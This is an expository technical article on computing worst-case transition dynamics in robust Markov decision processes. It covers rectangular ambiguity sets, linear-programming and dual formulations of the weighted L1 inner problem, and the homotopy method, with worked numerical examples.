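# Computing worst-case transition dynamics in robust Markov decision processes

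## What does it mean to compute worst-case dynamics?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. At each step, the system is in one of S states and a decision maker picks one of A actions. The system then moves to a random next state, and the decision maker receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The transition kernel P is the collection of these probability distributions, one for each state-action pair.

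A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It is deterministic if it prescribes one action per state, and randomised if it assigns probabilities to several. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier observations. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return, R(π, P), is the expected discounted total of the rewards, and the value function v gives that total for each starting state. When P is known, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, and standard algorithms find it efficiently.

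In practice P is rarely known. Analysts estimate it from records or from a simplified model, and their estimates are the nominal probabilities p̄. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that a policy tuned to the nominal probabilities can do much worse after even small changes in them. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single kernel with an ambiguity set 𝒫, the set of kernels that the analyst considers possible (many papers call it the uncertainty set). It asks for the policy with the best guaranteed return:

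maximise over π [ minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

The worst-case dynamics are the transition kernel that minimises the return of a given policy. By convention, an imagined opponent called nature sees the policy and picks this kernel.

The guarantee depends on whether the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains the true kernel. An exercise in the lecture notes of Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, quantifies this. If an analyst builds 𝒫 from data so that it contains the true kernel with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy earns no less than its computed worst-case return. A larger set gives more confidence but lowers the guaranteed return.

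### Why general sets are intractable

The robust objective contains two tasks, which Goyal and Grand-Clement call policy evaluation (finding the worst-case return of a given policy) and policy improvement (finding the policy whose worst case is best). Evaluation minimises the return over kernels for a fixed policy. This is NP-hard when 𝒫 is a general convex set, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm. The result may be surprising, because the policy and the kernel enter the return in much the same way, and maximising over policies for a fixed kernel is easy.

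Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that shows the source of the difficulty. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of n points joined by one-way links has a route that visits every point exactly once and ends where it began. Each point becomes a state with a single action, so the decision maker has nothing to decide. Nature can choose any transition probabilities along the links, provided that the probabilities leading into each state also sum to 1. The reward is 1 at the starting state and 0 everywhere else.

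Nature now keeps the system away from the starting state for as long as possible. The extra rule caps the average time between visits at n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature reaches this bound only if every gap between visits is exactly n steps, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that always computed the worst case quickly could therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

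The extra rule makes this hard because it ties the states together. Probability that flows into a state from one place limits what may flow in from another, so nature must choose the transitions out of all states jointly.

### Rectangular sets

Rectangularity forbids such ties. An ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of separate sets 𝒫(s,a), one for each state and action:

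𝒫 = { P : p(s,a) ∈ 𝒫(s,a) for every s and a }

Nature can then pick the distribution for one state and action without regard to its picks elsewhere. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only:

𝒫 = { P : (p(s,1), …, p(s,A)) ∈ 𝒫(s) for every s }

Here each element of 𝒫(s) consists of A distributions, one per action. Constraints may link the distributions for different actions in the same state, but not those for different states.

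The weighted L1 sets studied by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, come in both kinds. In the (s,a)-rectangular kind, 𝒫(s,a) holds every distribution p for which

Σᵢ wᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ κ

The sum runs over next states, the weights wᵢ are positive, and κ is the budget, the largest total deviation from the nominal probabilities that nature may use. In the s-rectangular version, the deviations summed over all actions in a state must stay within a single budget for that state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. But a set with a separate L1 budget for each action generally can't be expressed with a single shared budget, so an algorithm for shared budgets doesn't automatically handle separate ones.

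In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) allow any convex, non-negative measure of deviation that is zero only at p̄, and again cap its sum over actions.

When the set is rectangular, policy evaluation is no longer intractable in the sense above. For a fixed policy, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the action in state s is an element of 𝒫(s) and the reward is the decision maker's with the sign reversed. The usual theory applies, so a single kernel is worst from every starting state. Evaluation then reduces to a smaller minimisation at each state, which is manageable for convex sets with a simple enough description.

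Goyal and Grand-Clement object that rectangular sets let nature disturb each state independently even when a few common factors drive all the transitions, which can make the resulting policies too cautious. But Grand-Clément proves that the standard state-by-state recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the convex hull of the ambiguity set is s-rectangular. A modified recursion still works for some sets that couple the states. Goyal and Grand-Clement use one to compute the best policy efficiently when every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain factors and nature picks each factor independently.

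### The robust Bellman update

Dynamic programming improves an estimate of the value function one revision at a time. Hold the current estimate v fixed, and for a given state and action let z be the vector whose entry for each next state is the reward for moving there plus the discounted value of being there: z = r + γv. In an ordinary MDP the revised value of a state is the largest nominal average p̄·z among its actions. The robust Bellman update puts nature's choice in place of p̄. For an (s,a)-rectangular set it is

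new v(s) = max over a [ min over p ∈ 𝒫(s,a) of p·z(s,a) ]

For an s-rectangular set the decision maker chooses a vector d of action probabilities, and nature answers with a whole bundle of distributions:

new v(s) = max over d [ min over (p₁, …, p_A) ∈ 𝒫(s) of Σₐ dₐ pₐ·z(s,a) ]

The two formulas differ in what nature effectively observes before it chooses. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, nature observes the action. In the s-rectangular case, it observes the state and knows the policy, including the probabilities in d, but must choose before the decision maker draws an action.

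That difference determines whether randomising can help. If nature sees the action, its best reply to each action is the same whatever the probabilities in d. The decision maker is then averaging A fixed numbers, and no average exceeds the largest of them, so a deterministic policy suffices. If nature does not see the action, its best reply depends on d. Under a shared budget, a decision maker who always takes the same action lets nature use the whole budget on that action, while spreading the probability over several actions makes it less effective for nature to target any one of them.

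An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. The system is in a state with an exit and two available actions. The first action leads to the exit with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is the same unknown number between 0 and 1. Leaving is worth 1 by the first action and 2 by the second, staying gives no reward for that step, and γ = 1/2.

A decision maker who always takes the first action is guaranteed a return of only 0, because nature sets p = 0. The same is true of always taking the second action, because nature then sets p = 1. If the decision maker instead takes the first action with probability x, the return is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when p = 0 and 2x/(1 + x) when p = 1, and the worst p is always one of these two extremes. The guaranteed return is highest, at about 0.85, when the two returns are equal, which happens at x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73.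 The best policy is therefore randomised, and its probabilities are irrational even though every input is a simple number.

If each action had its own unknown exit probability, the set would be (s,a)-rectangular. Nature could then block both exits at once, and every policy, randomised or not, would have value zero. Ho and colleagues criticise (s,a)-rectangular sets for being too cautious, and this is an extreme case.

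For s-rectangular sets, some stationary policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if 𝒫 is convex. If 𝒫 contains only two kernels, for instance, a decision maker may be able to tell from the first transition which one nature picked and use that knowledge from then on. Weighted L1 sets are convex, so this problem does not arise.

Another apparent mismatch between the update and the original objective is that the objective has nature fix a single kernel for all time, whereas the update seems to let it choose again at every visit to a state. For rectangular sets, this extra freedom does not help nature against a stationary policy. Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that nature's best response to such a policy is itself a fixed kernel, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reproduces his lemma. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a related equivalence for decision makers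 who may use the whole history. With discounted returns, they can guarantee themselves the same amount whether nature must keep one kernel or may react to events.

### The inner problem

Take away the maximisation over actions, and the (s,a)-rectangular update comes down to one task:

minimise p·z over all p in 𝒫(s,a)

This is the inner problem. For a weighted L1 set, its solution is the probability vector p, with S entries, that gives the lowest average of z while keeping the weighted deviation from p̄ within κ. In the s-rectangular case, nature minimises over A such vectors jointly, subject to a shared budget. The decision maker chooses d in an outer problem, so the two problems cannot be separated action by action without further work.

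A single inner problem is not difficult, but value iteration, which repeats the update round after round, must solve one for every state and action in each round. Each round changes v, and with it z, so the previous round's solutions may no longer be the worst case. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so convergence can be slow when γ is close to 1. For example, with 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, if the first round changes no value by more than 1, a bound given by Grand-Clément guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 after about 920 rounds. With 10,000 inner problems per round, the total is more than nine million.

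The ordinary update needs as many rounds as the robust one under the same bound, but it computes a single average, p̄·z, instead of solving a minimisation. The time to compute this average grows in proportion to the number of states, S. For L1 sets the minimisation is a linear program, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the worst-case time for general-purpose solvers grows as roughly the fourth power of S. On that scaling, doubling the number of states doubles the time for the average and multiplies the time for the minimisation by about sixteen. The minimisation therefore takes up nearly all the computing time, so solving it faster makes it possible to handle larger robust MDPs.

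A case with four possible next states is small enough to work by hand. For one state and action, let

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z (reward plus discounted value) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| p̄ (nominal probability) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The nominal value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.6. All weights equal 1, so the L1 distance is unweighted, and nature's budget is κ = 0.8. Nature can, for example, shift 0.1 of probability from state 1 to state 4, which gives p = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and lowers the average to 2.3. Two entries change by 0.1 each, so this shift uses 0.2 of the budget and leaves 0.6. The inner problem is to find the distribution within the full budget that minimizes the average.

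## How does a linear program find the worst case?

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints that each require another weighted sum to equal a constant, or to be at most or at least a constant. Off-the-shelf software can solve programs of this form. The inner problem almost fits, since its objective p·z is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and the requirement that they add up to 1 constrains another such sum. Only the budget constraint doesn't fit, because the absolute deviation |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| is not linear in pᵢ.

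### Removing the absolute values

Linear constraints can express the budget directly, but their number doubles with each additional next state. The weighted deviation is at most κ exactly when Σᵢ ±wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄ᵢ) ≤ κ holds for every choice of plus and minus signs. This requires 16 constraints for four next states and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

The standard remedy is to add one variable per next state. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, let lᵢ stand for the deviation at next state i and minimise Σᵢ zᵢpᵢ over p and l together, subject to these constraints:

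| Constraint | How many | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| pᵢ − p̄ᵢ ≤ lᵢ | S | lᵢ covers any increase |
| p̄ᵢ − pᵢ ≤ lᵢ | S | lᵢ covers any decrease |
| pᵢ ≥ 0 | S | no negative probabilities |
| Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 | 1 | p is a distribution |
| Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ ≤ κ | 1 | the budget |

The first two rows together force lᵢ to be at least |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ|. Nothing stops lᵢ from being larger, but this does no harm, because overstating a deviation only wastes budget. If some choice of l fits within the budget, then the true deviations fit too. Conversely, if the true deviations fit, setting each lᵢ equal to its deviation satisfies every constraint. The program therefore allows exactly the distributions in the weighted L1 set. (Ho and colleagues write the budget as an equality. This allows the same distributions, since raising some lᵢ can always use up what is left.)

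The program has 2S variables and 3S + 2 constraints, so the four-state example has 8 variables and 14 constraints.

### Solving the example

In the example, nature minimises 4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄ with a budget of 0.8. Moving probability between states uses twice the amount moved from the budget, so nature can move 0.4 in total. The best destination is state 4, which has the lowest z. The best source is state 1, where each unit moved lowers the average by 3, but only 0.2 can be moved from there. The other 0.2 comes from state 2, where each unit moved lowers the average by 2.

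| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p̄ (nominal) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| p (worst case) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| l (deviation) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The worst-case average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6, down from the nominal 2.6.

A general solver reaches the same answer without distinguishing sources from destinations. The constraints describe a flat-sided body in 2S dimensions, and a linear objective always reaches its minimum at a corner. At a corner, at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are variables. The solution above meets eight constraints with equality: two at state 1 (p₁ = 0 and l₁ = p̄₁ − p₁), one at state 2, two at state 3, one at state 4, the total probability and the budget. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner while the objective improves, whereas interior-point methods move through the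 inside of the body.

### Proving that nothing is worse

The reasoning about sources and destinations is plausible, but it takes a short additional argument to show that no allowed distribution has an average below 1.6.

Lowering the first entry of z from 4 to 3 gives ẑ = (3, 3, 2, 1). Since probabilities are never negative, p·z is at least p·ẑ for every distribution p. The nominal average, p̄·ẑ, is 2.4. Subtracting 2 from every entry of ẑ does not change the difference between p·ẑ and p̄·ẑ, because both distributions sum to 1, and it leaves entries between −1 and 1. Each unit of deviation can therefore lower the average of ẑ by at most 1. With a budget of 0.8, p·z is at least 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6 for every allowed p. The distribution in the table reaches 1.6, so it is optimal.

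Linear programming has a systematic way to find arguments of this kind. Every minimisation has a companion maximisation, its dual, whose solutions are lower bounds on the minimum. For the inner problem, the dual is

maximise x + Σᵢ p̄ᵢyᵢ − κλ

subject to x + yᵢ ≤ zᵢ and −λwᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ λwᵢ for every i, with λ ≥ 0.

In the argument above, x = 2, y = (1, 1, 0, −1) and λ = 1. The same steps work for any values that satisfy the constraints. For every allowed p,

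p·z ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ(x + yᵢ) = x + Σᵢ p̄ᵢyᵢ + Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄ᵢ)yᵢ ≥ x + Σᵢ p̄ᵢyᵢ − κλ

The first inequality uses x + yᵢ ≤ zᵢ. The second holds because each |yᵢ| is at most λwᵢ and the weighted deviation is at most κ.

The number λ is the rate at which the worst case falls as the budget grows. At λ = 1, a small increase in the budget lowers the worst case by the same amount. With a budget of 0.81 instead of 0.8, nature could move another 0.005 of probability from state 2 to state 4 and bring the average down to 1.59.

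With equal weights of 1, the best x and y for a given price are easy to find. They amount to capping the entries of z at the smallest entry plus 2λ, then subtracting the cost of the budget from the nominal average. In the example this gives:

| Price λ | Capped z | Nominal average of capped z | Lower bound, after subtracting 0.8λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 2, 2, 1) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (3, 3, 2, 1) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
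| 1.5 | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 2.6 | 1.4 |

All three bounds are valid, but only the middle one is tight.

A pair of solutions, one to each program, therefore works as a certificate. Any allowed p gives an upper bound on the worst-case value, because nature could choose it. Any dual solution gives a lower bound. The small shift tried earlier, p = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), has an average of 2.3, and the price of 0.5 gives a lower bound of 1.5, so the worst case lies between 1.5 and 2.3. The best upper and lower bounds are equal, by a theorem that applies to every linear program with a finite optimum. The inner problem has a finite optimum because p̄ is always allowed and no average can fall below the smallest entry of z. Anyone can check a certificate with a few sums, without trusting the software that produced it.

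The dual bound is safer when a solver stops early, because it never exceeds the true worst-case value, whereas an allowed p that is not the worst case gives a value that is too high. Ho and colleagues prove that the robust Bellman update is monotone, meaning that lowering the value estimates never raises the result. Value iteration that starts below the true robust values and uses the dual bound for every inner problem therefore stays below them throughout.

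### One budget for several actions

In the s-rectangular case, suppose first that the decision maker has fixed the action probabilities d. Nature then minimises Σₐ dₐ pₐ·zₐ, where pₐ and zₐ are the vectors p and z for action a. This is still a linear program because each dₐ is a known number. It has 2SA variables, one total-probability constraint per action, and one budget constraint on the sum of the deviations over all actions.

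When d is also a choice, the objective multiplies one unknown, dₐ, by another, pₐ, and has a maximum outside a minimum. A linear program allows neither.

Duality removes both obstacles. For any fixed d, nature's minimum equals the maximum of its dual, so the decision maker's problem becomes a maximum over d of a maximum over dual variables. Two nested maximisations are simply one maximisation over all the variables:

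maximise Σₐ (xₐ + Σᵢ p̄ₐᵢyₐᵢ) − κλ

subject to

- Σₐ dₐ = 1 and dₐ ≥ 0 for every action
- xₐ + yₐᵢ ≤ dₐzₐᵢ for every action and next state
- −λwₐᵢ ≤ yₐᵢ ≤ λwₐᵢ for every action and next state
- λ ≥ 0

The program no longer contains nature's probabilities, so each dₐ multiplies only the constants in zₐ and not other unknowns. A single multiplier λ applies to all the actions because they share one budget. The program has SA + 2A + 1 variables, including d, so solving it gives the randomised policy for the state along with its worst-case value.

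Ho and colleagues give this program in an appendix, with each y split into the difference of two non-negative variables. They put a minus sign on the term in p̄, but the derivation gives a plus. With the minus sign, the objective in the four-state example could grow without limit.

Adding a second action to the example shows what the program returns. Action 1 is the original example, and action 2 has the same z but nominal probabilities (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so its nominal value is 2.5. The two actions share the budget of 0.8. A decision maker who always takes action 1 is guaranteed 1.6, as before. Always taking action 2 guarantees 1.7, because nature can move 0.4 of the probability from state 2 to state 4, which lowers the expected value by 2 per unit moved.

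The optimal solution of the larger program is d = (0.4, 0.6) with λ = 0.6, and its value is 2.06. It is again possible to check this by hand:

- **No response by nature pushes this policy below 2.06.** The policy's nominal value is 0.4 × 2.6 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.54. A unit of budget lowers action 1's average by at most 1.5, and action 2's by at most 1. After multiplying by the action probabilities, either use of the budget costs the decision maker at most 0.6 per unit. The full budget therefore costs at most 0.48.
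- **No policy guarantees more than 2.06.** Nature can spend 0.36 on action 1 and 0.44 on action 2, choosing p₁ = (0.02, 0.3, 0.4, 0.28) and p₂ = (0, 0.38, 0.3, 0.32). Both actions then have an average of exactly 2.06, so every mixture of them does too.

Randomising raises the guaranteed value from 1.7 to 2.06 here. The policy takes action 1 less often because nature can reduce that action's value more per unit of budget.

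### What the solver costs

The published cost figures count different things.

| Program | Growth in computing time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| One state and one action | S^4.5 | theoretical worst case |
| One state, all actions sharing a budget | S^4.5·A^4.5 | theoretical worst case |
| s-rectangular update by interior-point methods | A³S³ | practical estimate |

The two worst-case figures come from Ho and colleagues' work on partial policy iteration. The practical estimate comes from the 2026 paper on s-rectangular sets, where Ho and colleagues apply it to several kinds of ambiguity set, including weighted L1 sets. This estimate is the cube of A·S, the number of transition probabilities at one state, so it is most plausibly the time to solve the program for a single state. If so, updating all S states once takes time proportional to A³S⁴. For the smaller program with one action,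 Ho and colleagues call cubic growth in S typical of linear programming algorithms, which agrees with the practical estimate when A = 1.

These growth rates allow a comparison of shared and separate budgets, but they omit constant factors and so don't predict running times in seconds. If each action has its own budget, a state needs A small programs, which together take time on the order of A·S^4.5 in the worst case. A shared budget requires a single larger program, which multiplies that bound by A^3.5, or about 3,200 for ten actions. By the practical estimates, the factor is A², or 100 for ten actions.

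All of these running times are polynomial, meaning they grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, and complexity theory usually counts such problems as tractable. But they are for a single solve, and a round of value iteration needs S·A solves. Even if each solve takes time proportional to S³, a full round takes time proportional to A·S⁴, compared with A·S² for ordinary value iteration.

The earlier case with 1,000 states required solving more than nine million inner problems. If each took a hundredth of a second, the run would take about 25 hours. Without robustness, each inner problem would be replaced by the ordinary average p̄·z, and if that took a microsecond, the run would take about nine seconds. Ho and colleagues consider solving a linear program for every state and iteration prohibitively slow even with a few hundred states.

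Parallel processing and warm starts can reduce the running time. The programs within a round are independent, so they can be solved in parallel. Only z changes between rounds, so the previous worst-case distribution still satisfies every constraint and can serve as a starting point. Near convergence z barely changes, and that distribution is often still optimal or close to it. Neither measure changes how the worst-case time of a single solve grows with the size of the program.

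### What generality buys

A general linear programming solver can handle any polyhedral ambiguity set, meaning any set described by finitely many linear constraints. Without needing a new algorithm, an analyst can add upper and lower limits on individual probabilities, require one outcome to be at least as likely as another, or combine a shared budget with separate budgets for each action.

Suppose an engineer knows that the probability of state 4 can't exceed 0.4. Adding the constraint p₄ ≤ 0.4 to the four-state example changes the worst case to p = (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and raises its value from 1.6 to 1.7. Nature still takes 0.2 from each of the first two states, but now has to move 0.1 of that total to state 3. The linear program needs only the one extra constraint, while a method that assumes all the moved probability goes to state 4 would have to be changed.

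Such additions can also affect the policy. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues forbid nature from using transitions whose nominal probability is zero, because allowing them can make the policy too cautious. This restriction also makes the linear program faster to solve, because it fixes those probabilities at zero and their variables can be dropped. If only 20 next states remain possible, the program for one action has 40 variables, however many states the whole problem has.

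Linear programs can only handle sets with flat sides. A limit on the sum of squared deviations, for example, has a curved boundary and needs a conic solver, which extends the same approach to certain curved constraints. In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann and coauthors computed s-rectangular updates with off-the-shelf linear and conic solvers, but Ho and colleagues consider this approach suitable mainly for small problems.

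## How does the homotopy method trace the worst case as the budget grows?

The homotopy method solves the inner problem for all budgets from zero upwards in a single pass, whereas a general solver treats each budget as a separate problem. For weighted L1 sets, the worst-case running time of that pass grows far more slowly with S than that of one general solve. Ho and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021) published its final form in *Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs*. The method handles one state and action at a time, so it applies directly to (s,a)-rectangular sets.

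A homotopy method starts from a problem with an obvious answer and continuously deforms it into the one that needs solving. With a budget of zero, nature can only choose p̄, so the worst-case value is the average p̄·z. As the budget rises, the method follows the worst-case distribution as it moves away from p̄ along a path of straight segments. Ho and colleagues note the method's resemblance to LARS, which statisticians use to trace the coefficients of a penalised regression (the lasso) as the penalty changes.

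Let ξ stand for a budget that varies, while κ remains the budget in the problem at hand. The response function gives the worst case at each budget:

q(ξ) = minimum of p·z over all distributions p with Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ξ

The inner problem asks for a single value, q(κ).

### The shape of the response function

The constraints of the dual program from the previous section do not contain the budget, which appears only in the term −κλ of the objective. Any dual solution therefore gives a lower bound at every budget, and this bound is a straight line in ξ with slope −λ. At each budget, q(ξ) is the height of the highest such line. Only the finitely many corners of the dual program matter, so q is the maximum of finitely many lines and is therefore piecewise linear and convex.

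In the four-state example, the three prices tried earlier (1.5, 1 and 0.5) happen to give every line that matters, apart from the floor at the smallest entry of z:

q(ξ) = max { 2.6 − 1.5ξ, 2.4 − ξ, 1.9 − 0.5ξ, 1 }

At ξ = 0.8 the second line is the highest, with the familiar value of 1.6.

Convexity means that each extra unit of budget lowers the average by no more than the unit before it, because nature makes the most damaging changes first.

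### Why only two probabilities change at a time

The homotopy method avoids the slow work of listing all the dual corners because each sloping piece of q corresponds to a simple exchange of probability between two states.

This follows from counting constraints. The linear program for the inner problem has 2S variables, so 2S independent constraints hold with equality at a corner. Two of these are the total probability and the budget, and the other 2S − 2 must come from the states' inequalities. Each state has three inequalities, but they involve only two variables, pᵢ and lᵢ, so each state can supply at most two independent equalities. The S states could therefore supply up to 2S equalities in total, but at a corner they supply exactly two fewer.

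If a state supplies two equalities, its probability stays at either 0 or p̄ᵢ as the budget changes. Only the probability of a state that supplies fewer than two can change, and there are at most two such states. One probability cannot change alone, because the probabilities must sum to 1. So on each sloping piece of q, exactly two probabilities change, by equal and opposite amounts. Ho and colleagues call the state that loses probability the donor and the state that gains it the receiver.

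The solution found earlier for a budget of 0.8, p = (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), fits this pattern. State 1 has zero probability, state 3 has its nominal probability, and part of state 2's probability has moved to state 4.

### What an exchange costs

Suppose a small amount of probability m moves from donor j to receiver i. The average changes by m(zᵢ − zⱼ), so the exchange helps nature only if zᵢ is smaller than zⱼ. The receiver is at or above its nominal probability, so its deviation grows and uses mwᵢ of the budget. The donor's effect on the budget depends on where it starts relative to its own nominal probability.

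**The donor is at or below its nominal probability.** Its deviation grows too, and the exchange uses m(wᵢ + wⱼ) in total. The change in q per unit of budget is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

**The donor is above its nominal probability.** In this case it received probability earlier and is now returning it. Its deviation shrinks, which frees mwⱼ of the budget, so the exchange uses only m(wᵢ − wⱼ). The slope is

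(zᵢ − zⱼ) / (wᵢ − wⱼ)

The second kind of exchange requires wᵢ to be larger than wⱼ. If it were not, state i would have both a lower z and no higher a weight than state j, and nature would have had no reason to put extra probability in state j in the first place. (The 2018 paper gives the correct slope for this case but reverses the sign of the rates at which the two probabilities change. The 2021 version corrects this.)

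A state that has fallen below its nominal probability never regains probability as the budget grows. While it is below, some other state must be above its nominal probability. If that state were the donor, the exchange would undo an earlier one and free budget instead of using it. If a third state were the donor, three states would be away from their resting points, but at most two can be.

### The algorithm

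The method runs through a list of possible exchanges once:

1. For every pair of states, compute the slope of an ordinary exchange and, if the receiver has the larger weight, the slope of a return. Keep the negative slopes.
2. Sort them from steepest to shallowest.
3. Start with ξ = 0, p = p̄ and q = p̄·z.
4. Take the next exchange on the list. Skip it if the donor has nothing to give. Otherwise move probability until the donor reaches its lower bound, which is 0 in an ordinary exchange and p̄ⱼ in a return.
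5. Add the budget used to ξ, add the slope times that budget to q, and record the new point. Go back to step 4 until the list ends.

The recorded points are the breakpoints of q, and straight lines between them give all the other values. If only q(κ) is needed, the method can stop when ξ reaches κ, usually partway through an exchange, and return both the worst-case distribution and its value. When several actions share a budget, the next section's method needs the complete curve for each action.

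One pass is enough because q is convex. Its slope only becomes shallower as the budget grows, so an exchange steeper than the current one cannot become useful later, even if its donor had no probability to transfer when the method considered that exchange.

Ho and colleagues prove by contradiction that the computed curve equals q. Every recorded point comes from an actual distribution within the budget, so the curve cannot lie below q. If it lay above q somewhere, there would be a budget at which the two first separate. Just beyond that budget, q would fall more steeply than the computed curve, so a steeper exchange would have to be possible there. But the method takes the steepest possible exchange at every point, so it would already have chosen that one.

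Every point on the curve uses the same fixed z, so the curve shows only how the worst case of a single update depends on the budget. Changing κ in the robust MDP changes the values v and therefore z, so the curve does not show how the final value depends on the budget.

### The path with equal weights

In the four-state example, all weights are 1, so moving one unit of probability always uses two units of budget. Returns cannot occur because they require unequal weights. The slope depends only on the gap in z between donor and receiver, and for any donor the gap is widest when the receiver is state 4, which has the lowest z.

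| Exchange | Slope | Probability moved | ξ afterwards | p afterwards | q(ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 2.6 |
| 1 → 4 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 2.0 |
| 2 → 4 | −1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6) | 1.4 |
| 3 → 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |

A budget of 0.8 runs out two thirds of the way through the second exchange, at q = 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. The curve is flat for budgets above 1.8, because all the probability is already in the worst state.

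When the weights are equal and κ is known in advance, there is no need to compute slopes at all. An older procedure gives the answer directly:

1. Sort the states by z.
2. Add κ/2 to the probability of the state with the lowest z, but do not let it exceed 1.
3. Remove the same amount from the other states, starting with the highest z and emptying each state before going on to the next.

This is the homotopy path with all the exchanges up to κ carried out together. The previous section solved the example by hand in this way.

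Jaksch, Ortner and Auer describe this procedure in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and credit it to Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman. They use it to find the best case instead of the worst. Their algorithm, UCRL2, learns an unknown MDP by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that its observations allow, which makes it more likely to try actions it has rarely tried. The procedure therefore adds probability to the state with the highest value and removes it from those with the lowest, and reversing the order of the states gives the worst-case version.

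In their setting the reward does not depend on the next state, so the order of the states is the same for every state-action pair. Each round therefore needs only one sort, plus about S further steps for each pair. A full round takes time proportional to S²A, the same growth as in ordinary value iteration. If rewards depend on the next state, as the definition z = r + γv allows, the order can differ between pairs, and each pair may need its own sort.

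Petrik and Subramanian, in *RAAM* (2014), give the worst-case version of the procedure and observe that it needs only a threshold, so the states don't have to be sorted. States with z above the threshold lose all their probability, a state exactly at the threshold may lose part of it, and those below lose nothing. The threshold is the value of z at which the nominal probability, added up from the highest z downwards, first reaches κ/2. In the example κ/2 is 0.4. State 1 contributes 0.2 and state 2 brings the sum to 0.5, so the threshold is state 2's z of 3, which is also the level at which the dual solution capped z.

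A selection algorithm can find this threshold without sorting all the states. It splits the states at the median of z, adds up the probability in the upper half, and continues in whichever half contains the threshold. Each step handles half as many states as the one before, so the total work grows only in proportion to S.

In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method computes the worst-case distribution and not only its value, "unlike previous methods". This is too strong for unweighted sets, because the procedures of Jaksch and colleagues and of Petrik and Subramanian also return the distribution. The real advance is for weighted sets. In their slides for the paper, Ho and colleagues list fast earlier algorithms for the unweighted (s,a)-rectangular case but none for the weighted one.

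### The path with unequal weights

Weights let an analyst make errors in some probabilities use more of nature's budget than equal errors in others. Sorting by z works because there is a single receiver and donors give up their probability in order of z. Weights remove both features, as an example from Ho and colleagues shows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
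| p̄ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| w | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

State 4 is the worst place for the system to go, but changing its probability costs twice as much as changing that of state 2. The nominal average is 1.30. Nine exchanges have negative slopes, and the method takes them in this order:

| Exchange | Slope | What happens | ξ afterwards | q(ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 4, return | −2.9 | state 1 has nothing to return | 0 | 1.30 |
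| 1 → 3, return | −1.4 | state 1 has nothing to return | 0 | 1.30 |
| 1 → 2 | −1.0 | 0.2 moves | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 1 → 4 | −0.967 | state 1 is empty | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 2 → 4, return | −0.9 | 0.2 moves | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 1 → 3 | −0.467 | state 1 is empty | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 → 4 | −0.375 | 0.3 moves | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 2 → 4 | −0.3 | 0.3 moves | 2.7 | 0 |
| 3 → 2 | −0.2 | state 3 is empty | 2.7 | 0 |

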